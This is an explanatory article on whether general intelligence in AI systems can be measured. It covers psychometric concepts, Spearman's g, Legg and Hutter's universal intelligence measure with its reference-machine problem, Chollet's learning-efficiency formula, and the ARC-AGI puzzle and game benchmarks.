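# Can general intelligence be measured? Single scores of abstract cognitive ability in AI systems

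## What it takes to measure a mental ability

Measuring intelligence means assigning numbers to people or machines so that a higher number stands for more of some mental ability. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century. Since the arrival of large language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text), developers, journalists and governments have begun to call one AI system more intelligent than another, much as they would call one parcel heavier than another. Weight is a quantity, but it is an open question whether intelligence in AI systems is one too, and whether a test could measure it if it were.

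AI developers and researchers do not agree on what "general intelligence" means. Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* collected some of the competing definitions of artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a machine with broad, human-like ability. OpenAI's charter defines it by economic output. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from no AI to superhuman, but left open which tasks should determine a system's level and how many tasks make a system general. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, thought AI researchers were often overconfident about measuring intelligence at all.

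Psychologists have not agreed on what intelligence is in people either. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen different definitions. But psychologists did work out what a test must do before its scores mean anything, and most of those requirements also apply to tests of machines.

### From a concept to a score

Intelligence is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from scores. This is not a flaw in itself, since energy in physics and fitness in biology are constructs too, as Gignac and Szodorai point out. But measuring a construct requires a procedure that turns it into a number, and choosing that procedure is called operationalising it. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence abstractly as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and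 thought. Nobody can score that capacity directly, so their operational definition replaces the "novel goal" with a novel standardised task, which every test-taker meets under the same instructions and whose answers experts can agree to mark right or wrong. This leaves out the many goals in life that have no agreed right answer. Any intelligence test gives up part of the concept to make it scorable, and three properties help to tell whether that was a good trade.

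Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when a person steps on it twice in a minute. A scale that always adds two kilos also passes this check, so a good measure needs more than reliability. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a one-point gap between two models may be noise. Few researchers check whether it is. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing the results.

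Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. The classic paper on the the subject, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), explains it using the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. A column of mercury does not resemble heat, but it rose as things felt hotter, different observers read it the same way, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. The kinetic theory of gases then explained why heat and the height of the column go together. By that point, people trusted the thermometer more than touch, the original standard.

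Intelligence tests have a partly similar history. Schools first valued Alfred Binet's scale for children because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would accept the score and look for what was distorting the teachers' view or the child's schoolwork. But intelligence testing still has no accepted account of what produces the scores, as kinetic theory provides for temperature, so the evidence for validity has to come mostly from patterns of correlation.

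A test should correlate with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates convergent validity with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with FrontierMath scores, they would be evidence of something broader than mathematics, or of something else entirely, such as the size of the model. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

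Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same attribute in the same way in two different groups. A mathematics exam made of long word problems, for example, may rank native speakers by mathematical ability but partly rank pupils who arrived in the country last year by reading ability, so the two groups' marks are not comparable. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* (Rodríguez-Cancino and Concha-Salgado, 2023) examined one of the most widely used intelligence tests for children, using data from 740 Chilean pupils aged 6 to 16. Invariance held fully between boys and girls but only partly between age groups, so a difference in scores between a younger and an older child might come from the test rather than the ability. If invariance can hold only partly between groups of schoolchildren, nobody should assume it holds between a person and a language model. The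 computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that passes a human exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same mark can do.

### Spearman's correlations

The idea that one number might summarise mental ability rests on an empirical finding. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared how the pupils of a preparatory school ranked in four school subjects, in music, and in telling apart two nearly identical tones. Each number below is the correlation between two of these rankings, where 1 means that they agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

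| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every entry is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold: scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Some entries are odd. For example, musical talent correlated more strongly with classics than with the ability to hear a difference in pitch.

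Spearman also noticed that each measure in the table correlates most with classics, then French, then English, then mathematics, apart from two ties. In later work he checked for a stricter pattern, in which the columns are multiples of one another. The 1904 figures come fairly close. Dividing the classics column by the French column, row by row from English down to music, gives ratios between 1.02 and 1.16. This is roughly what one would expect if each test drew on a single shared ability to its own fixed degree, plus something specific to that test, because the correlation between two tests would then be the product of their two degrees.

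The main series rests on only 22 pupils, those who took music lessons. By the usual modern formula, a correlation of 0.40 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.70. Spearman thought the errors were far smaller.

His treatment of reliability has lasted better. Two exam papers in the same subject correlated at 0.86 on average, and two complete sets of exams at 0.95, so even the best of his measures contained some noise, and noise makes two things look less alike than they are. His remedy was to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. To show that this works, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, while his hits correlated with hers at only 0.52. The correction gives

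$$\frac{0.52}{\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.36}} \approx 1.00$$

which is the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands. Applied to his school data, the same formula led Spearman to conclude that one common function lay behind all the different branches of intellectual activity. That was too strong, and later psychologists needed further factors to account for the scores. The positive manifold itself has held up. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper that applies these methods to language models, notes that researchers have found it again across many sets of tests and many populations.

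Factor analysis is the family of methods that turns such a table into a smaller number of dimensions. A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Let four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If each test is scaled so that its variance (the spread of its scores) is 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the four scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of one half, and the variance of the sum is a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries in the table, or 10 / 4 = 2.5. A single dimension therefore accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5 per cent of the differences between people on the four tests. The other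 three dimensions have eigenvalues of 0.5 each. If the tests were unrelated, each dimension would account for 25 per cent.

Strictly, this calculation is principal component analysis, which divides up all of the variance, including noise. Factor analysis in the narrow sense models only the variance that the tests share. In the example, it would give each test a correlation of about 0.71 with the factor (because 0.71 times 0.71 is about 0.5), and the factor would account for half of the variance instead of 62.5 per cent. Published percentages depend on this choice, so comparing them across studies requires checking which method produced them.

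The general factor in people's scores on many mental tests is called g. According to Krakauer's summary, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores. Separately constructed sets of tests have yielded versions of g that correlate with one another above 0.95, so g does not depend heavily on which tests are chosen.

### A summary or a cause

The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the correlations. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity in a table of scores, from psychological g, a single capacity in the head that makes the scores correlate. Supporters of the causal reading have proposed that this capacity is mental energy, processing speed or a particular network in the brain. Others accept only the statistic. Tredoux (2025), who sides with Spearman, reports in *A Gaggle of Gs* that Spearman's long-standing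 critic Godfrey Thomson accepted factor analysis as description but doubted the causal claims that people based on it.

A consumer price index usefully summarizes thousands of prices in one figure, but it doesn't cause any of them to rise. If g is a similar summary, it can still predict things, and it does have a record of predicting how people perform at school and at work. Whether g is a summary or a cause matters when somebody wants to intervene. A company choosing between two AI models might be content with a summary that predicts well, but a developer who hopes that training a model on mathematics will also improve its legal reasoning is assuming that the two abilities share a cause.

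Most psychologists who accept g now also recognize more specific abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines the work of three psychologists, arranges mental abilities in three layers. General ability is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as working memory, visual processing and processing speed, each of which divides into narrower skills. The children's test in the Chilean study has a similar structure, with ten main subtests that produce five broad scores and an overall IQ above them.

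Two of the broad abilities matter most for machines. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, such as completing a new pattern of abstract shapes. Crystallised ability is the use of knowledge and skills already acquired, such as defining the word "ambiguous". Whether a task tests fluid ability depends as much on the test-taker's past as on the task. A puzzle that is new to a child may be routine for a model whose training data contained thousands like it, and a high score would then be evidence of what Gignac and Szodorai would call achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. A tester can make a reasonable guess at what is new to a child, but it is far harder to do so for a system trained on much of the internet.

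### Testing machines

A benchmark is roughly a test paper for AI models. Bean and colleagues break one down into the thing to be measured, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the thing to be measured is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key exactly. The task or the metric can fail to match the ability being measured. A benchmark that requires answers in a strict format partly tests formatting. If the questions come from an exam that forbids calculators, they will use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a good score will be little evidence of ability with larger ones.

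Another problem with borrowed questions is that a model's training data may already contain them, or close copies of them. This is called contamination. The usual defence is a private test set, whose tasks the benchmark's makers withhold from developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

A language model on its own only turns input into output. During a test, it runs inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A harness that lets the model keep notes or try again after a mistake can raise the score without any change to the model, so the score measures the model and harness together.

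A measure of general ability in AI systems has to meet three demands. It must cover many domains, because skill in one does not guarantee skill in another. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do little else. The measure must also be hard to game. AI companies, as Krakauer notes, optimise their models against benchmarks they know, whereas children are not redesigned between IQ tests. Finally, the measure must stay usable as systems grow stronger. Once every leading model scores close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, so they replace it with a harder one. The new benchmark separates the models again, but its scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones. Testing beyond human level is also difficult because somebody has to know the right answers.

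Researchers hold five main views on what such a measure should capture, if it can capture anything.

1. Intelligence is average success over all the tasks a computer could be set, a formal version of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's phrase, quoted by Gignac and Szodorai, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".
2. Intelligence is efficiency in learning new tasks, which for the AI researcher François Chollet means how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.
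3. General ability is a common factor, the single dimension that analysts extract from many models' scores on many benchmarks, as psychologists extract g from people's test scores.
4. General ability is a profile of separate abilities, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues base on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and compare with the abilities of a well-educated adult.
5. There is no single quantity to measure, because, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued to Scientific American, different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities get in each other's way.

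## The view that intelligence is average success across all computable tasks

The broadest possible test of general ability would give a system every task and average the results. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed this idea as a formula by giving a mathematical meaning to each part of their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments.

### From the phrase to the formula

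An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pushing buttons, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. They take turns, with the environment returning an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replying with an action. The reward conveys the goal because a tester cannot assume that every agent understands instructions, which is also why animal trainers use treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

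Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward it gives never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. (Equal weights over all possible problems would also give every agent the same average score, by the no-free-lunch theorem.) Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests also depend on this principle. A person who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58.

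To weight environments by simplicity, one has to measure it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print "0" a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, since no program much shorter than the record itself would reproduce it. An environment that a computer can simulate is also a program, so it has a complexity too. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

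$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score. $E$ is the set of permitted environments, and $\mu$ is one of them. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest program.

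Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. The shortest program for this game takes 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. In the second, the agent has to sort cards, and the shortest program takes 10 bits, so its weight is 1/1024. (Real programs would be longer.) Agent A earns 0.6 from the button game and nothing from the cards. Agent B earns 0.5 from the button game and the full 1.0 from the cards.

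$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.6}{8} + \frac{0}{1024} = 0.0750 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{8} + \frac{1.0}{1024} \approx 0.0635$$

A comes out ahead, because B's perfect record with the cards adds less than 0.001 to its score.

But the lengths of 3 and 10 bits hold only in one programming language. The language in which complexity is counted is called the reference machine, and a different one may have a built-in command for sorting. In that language the card game might take 3 bits and the button game 10:

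$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.6}{1024} + \frac{0}{8} \approx 0.0006 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{1024} + \frac{1.0}{8} \approx 0.1255$$

Now B's score is more than 200 times A's, and neither agent has changed.

A program written in one language will run in another if a translator is placed before it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity. This makes the choice of language harmless for many purposes, but here complexity is in the exponent of each weight. The 7-bit shift in the example changes each weight by a factor of 128, and a 100-bit shift would change it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

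### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter estimated how several kinds of agent would score. An agent that acts at random scores very low. The chess computer Deep Blue does too, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments and not an especially simple one. A basic learner that only records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that also remembers the previous turn does better, and one that plans two turns ahead does better still. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The scale therefore extends above human level, although no computer could run AIXI.

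In theory, the measure covers every domain and stays usable beyond human ability. The idea of gaming it also makes little sense, because Legg and Hutter accept that a machine that succeeded everywhere by looking up stored answers in a gigantic table would be highly intelligent. They also ignore how much computation a machine uses, arguing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities cleverer than a human because its brain is smaller. Learning speed does affect the score, because an agent loses rewards while it is still working out what to do. Experience from before the test does not count against an agent, and this is the main thing Chollet's definition changes.

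The measure covers all computable tasks, but the simplest ones get most of the weight. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95 per cent of the total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same complaint: almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at 100 or below almost completely determine the score. A genius who was careless at trivial games would therefore score badly. This is a serious defect in a measure meant for advanced AI systems, which differ from one another mostly on hard tasks.

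### Two objections to the definition

Nobody can compute the score, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for each task. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what all the shorter ones do, and no general procedure can identify all those that never stop running. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a usable test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians can define as the absence of any regularity. No finite set of checks could confirm that a sequence is random in this sense, but if randomness were defined as passing a particular set of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This seems a good reply, because an ideal that nobody can compute may still show testers what to approximate.

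The dependence on the reference machine is harder to answer, because it affects the ideal measure itself. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can make AIXI score close to the minimum. If AIXI, built on some ordinary reference machine, starts by pressing the left button, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that presses left first and the maximum reward forever to any other agent. This environment is computable, so some reference machine gives it 99.9 per cent of the weight and leaves 0.1 per cent to all the others. Measured on that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999. The construction uses only the agent's first move, so it works against any agent whose first move is predictable. It also doesn't require an enormous change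 of reference machine, since every other environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, as it would if its program became about ten bits longer.

A similar trick gives a bad agent a high score. For any agent program, even one that does nothing, one can put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts as that program would, and gives no further reward once it deviates. Leike and Hutter proved that the chosen program can come as close as one likes to the highest possible score, and they called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

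One reply is that nobody would choose such a language. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another, with short translators more likely than long ones. He looked for stable probabilities that would single out the natural machines, but no such probabilities exist. Another option is to accept only languages with short translators to and from some agreed language, but somebody still has to choose that language.

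Still, the proof only shows that terrible reference machines exist. It doesn't establish how much rankings vary between languages people might actually use, which researchers can try to find out.

### Putting the idea into practice

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) is the most direct attempt to put this view into practice. Legg and Veness generated programs at random, one symbol at a time. Any particular long program is less likely to be generated than a short one, so the sampling gives shorter programs more weight without any need to compute complexities, and the agent's score is its average reward over the sample. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight commands, to which they added one for producing random symbols. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the rest twice, once with the sign of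 the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

Each test ran most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were random play, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. Q-learning is a standard method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn, so the length of the test can also change the ranking.

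Small changes to the reference machine, such as a different number of symbols or a different order of outputs, made no qualitative difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the changes were all variations on one language. Legg and Veness note that a language like Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour those built from logical rules, but they tried neither. They described their result as a single data point. The expected ranking is also weak evidence of validity, like the agreement between Binet's early scores and teachers' opinions. It covers only a handful of simple learning programs.

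Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for people, animals and machines, and that a tester could stop at any time and still get a usable score. They made the complexity of an environment computable by adding a penalty for running time to the length of its program. They left out environments in which the agent's actions stop making a difference, and required random play to average zero. To keep trivial environments from dominating, they made the test adaptive. It starts with the simplest environments and very short time slots, then gets harder when the agent succeeds and easier when it fails. A fast agent could still cheat by acting at random until it got lucky, then stopping to keep its good average, so they made the average fall if the agent stops acting.

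Awkwardly, Q-learning scored about as well as humans on a simplified version of the test that left out the adaptive part. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave this version to Q-learning and to 20 students and staff of a university department. The player moved around a network of three to nine cells with two other figures, which each followed a fixed, repeating pattern. One figure left positive rewards and the other negative ones, and the player had to work out which was which. Over seven games, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the humans 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

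The set-up may explain some of this, since the experimenters had tuned Q-learning's settings on thousands of similar environments and the longest game lasted only 80 moves. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference. They mainly blamed the weighting towards simple environments, which leaves little room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) later judged that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

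The tie may also mean that the test measured universal intelligence roughly correctly, but that universal intelligence is not what people mean by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Either way, just as people once trusted touch over the thermometer, the experimenters trusted their own judgement over the test.

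Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, replace random programs with existing tests. They argue that sampling seldom produces a complex task, and that a developer cannot learn what a system is good at from its score on thousands of meaningless programs. They also correct for two faults of a plain average. The first is that similar tests can dominate it. If a benchmark contains ten nearly identical arithmetic tests and one language test, a plain average is mostly an arithmetic score. The second is that easy tests count as much as hard ones.

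Their framework places each test at a point in a space. Similar tests lie close together, and complex tests lie far from the origin. The tests together enclose a volume, which shrinks according to how badly the system performs on each of them, and the volume that remains is the system's score. A tenth copy of an arithmetic test adds no volume. The ideal measure of a test's complexity is

$$C(\mu) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{MDL}\left(\pi_{\min}^{V,\mu}\right) dV$$

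where $\pi_{\min}^{V,\mu}$ is the smallest system that can reach performance $V$ on test $\mu$, and MDL is the length of its shortest description. The integral adds up these lengths over all levels of performance from 0 to 1. This reverses two of Legg and Hutter's choices. Complexity now belongs to the system that solves the task rather than to the environment, and complex tasks count for more instead of less.

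Pereyda and Holder evaluated known AI systems on small suites of simple, well-understood tasks covering only a few dimensions of ability, and left large modern systems to future work. Their ideal complexity cannot practically be computed either, so they estimate it using baseline systems, and they warn that a badly chosen baseline could make the results highly inaccurate. They therefore face an arbitrary choice of baseline, much as Legg and Hutter did with the reference machine.

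## The view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) treats skill as something that intelligence produces, so a measure of intelligence has to take into account what a system started with and how much practice it needed. A machine that succeeded everywhere by looking up stored answers would be highly intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, but would have almost no intelligence under Chollet's.

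### How to buy skill

People have to learn chess, and whatever helps someone learn to play it well probably helps them learn other things too, so chess skill is decent evidence of intelligence in a person. In the 1970s many researchers expected the same to hold for machines. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess was known to involve planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. It does in people, but Deep Blue won by searching through moves with rules that its programmers had supplied, so its makers learned how to build a chess computer but not much about thinking.

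Developers can make a machine skilled at a task by building in knowledge of that task. If an engineer studies one type of IQ-test question and writes a program that answers it, the program's success reflects the engineer's intelligence rather than its own. An early example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved the geometric analogies found in IQ tests.

Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. The program barely generalises, but a developer can generate unlimited practice for a video game, and with enough of it even this program would play well. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained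 on 45,000 years of play. It could only play a restricted version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence without knowing how much knowledge and practice went into it. The developers' knowledge matters too, because they may have foreseen a situation that is new to the machine and prepared the machine for it. Chollet wants tests to measure what he calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

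Chollet also rejects the idea of a universal scale, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. People's results on a set of athletic tests would probably all correlate, and we could extract a general fitness factor, but a high score would not mean that someone could cope with any physical task, such as surviving on Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when psychologists asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a scope, meaning a set of tasks that count and a value for each. Chollet chooses the tasks that people can do, and admits that the choice is subjective. Legg and Hutter's choice of a reference machine was subjective too, but a list of tasks makes it much easier to see what one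 is choosing.

### The definition and its formula

On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks within some scope. Chollet puts this into a formula by comparing the lengths of programs.

For a given task and a level of skill that counts as solving it, let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches this level. Its length in bits, $K(S)$, is the Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter also used. $K(S \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ given $X$. Roughly, it measures how much of the solution is missing from $X$.

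Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it meets the task:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}$$

Here $A_0$ is the system in its initial state. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects $P$. A language model's initial state includes everything it learned in training, so under this definition its training data count as prior knowledge to the extent that they help with the task.

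Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives while it learns the task:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \Big[ K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t) \Big]$$

At step $t$, the system is in state $A_t$ and receives the data $d_t$. Information that the system has already learned adds nothing to its total experience. But if the system fails to learn something, the same information counts again the next time it appears, so slow learners accumulate more experience to reach the same skill.

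Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution is missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in training:

$$G = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{K(S)}$$

Chollet illustrates this with points on a line, which a program has to label true or false. In training, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest programs that fits both is "true if greater than 0". The test point is −0.1, which is true, so the short program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The short program had discarded information from training that was useful in the test. If the simplest program that fits the training data also does well enough in the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task needs no generalisation.

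The intelligence of the system over its scope is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\operatorname{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{G}{P + E} \right]$$

The average runs over all tasks $T$ in the scope. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. Each $C$ is a possible course of training that ends in a solution. $p_C$ is the probability of that course, so a system that only sometimes learns the task scores lower.

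In an example with made-up numbers, three systems learn to solve the same task equally well, each has only one possible course of training, and $\omega_T \theta_T$ is 1.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If a quick learner, a slow learner and a system prepared in advance all reach the same level of skill at a task, a test of skill would give them the same mark. A measure of learning efficiency would rank them in that order. The slow learner scores lower than the quick one because it needed the same lessons several times. The prepared system needed hardly any practice, but it scores lowest because it started with nine tenths of the solution and had little left to work out.

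The choice of programming language affects this measure less than it affects Legg and Hutter's, because complexity enters only as a fraction of the solution's length. A shift of 100 bits hardly matters if the solution is 10,000 bits long, but it could matter a lot if the solution is very short.

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula either, and nobody has worked out priors, experience or generalisation difficulty for a real system. Chollet writes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. He meant the formula as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence, and published a test along with it.

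### Grid puzzles

The test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, cannot measure the three quantities, so its design roughly controls them. Its puzzles need little prior knowledge, come with very few examples, and differ from one another.

To limit priors, Chollet relied on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which says that people are born with basic expectations about the world. They expect objects to hold together, to keep existing, and to affect one another only by contact. They recognise that some things pursue goals. They also have a sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as distance or the difference between inside and outside. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to require only this knowledge, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Psychologists have not settled exactly which expectations are innate, and Chollet acknowledges that the puzzles may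 not capture them correctly.

In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The table below simplifies it to single rows, with R for a red cell, B for a blue cell and a dot for an empty cell.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R . . . B . | . . . R B . |
| Example 2 | . R . . . B | . . . . R B |
| Test | B . . . . R | ? |

The test-taker has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to the test row. "Move red three cells to the right" fits both examples, but in the test it would push the red cell off the edge. "Move red towards blue until they touch" also fits both examples, and it gives the right answer (B R . . . .). Somebody who thinks in terms of objects and contact will probably find the second rule at once, while a program that only looks for a pattern in the positions may well settle on the first.

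The real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and each comes with 3.3 examples on average. The test-taker has to work out the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell correctly. The original rules allowed three attempts at each test grid. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so a nearly correct grid gets no credit.

The first version had 1,000 different puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation. Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private as a test set. Most of the puzzles were made by hand, because if a program had generated them, a developer could have solved them all by working out how the program operated. At the time, Chollet expected this design to prevent developers from writing solutions to the private puzzles in advance and to make it hard to produce millions of practice puzzles.

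ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules harder to work out. Some puzzles apply several rules in sequence, for example, or use a symbol whose meaning is defined within the puzzle. People spend an average of about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on one from the first version.

Chollet acknowledged that the original test didn't quantify generalisation difficulty, and that nobody had shown its scores predicted anything outside the test. He also disliked marking each puzzle only as right or wrong, because this doesn't show how much information the test-taker needed. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for one example after another until it could answer reliably, then counting how much feedback it had used. This would be closer to his definition of intelligence, in which experience is part of the denominator. The third version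 of the test uses this idea in a different form.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. In the official tests, a model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Each game, which the designers call an environment, has a series of levels. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

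ARC Prize's guide for developers contains the full code of a sample game, which is not part of the benchmark but shows what it is like to start without knowing the controls or the goal. The first level has a single coloured block on an empty background. A player might press a direction key and then click on the background, neither of which has any effect. It then clicks on the block, which disappears, and a new level appears with four blocks. The player can now reasonably guess that clicking on a block removes it and that removing all the blocks wins. If it is right, it can clear the second level in four clicks. The remaining levels have 9, 16 and 64 blocks.

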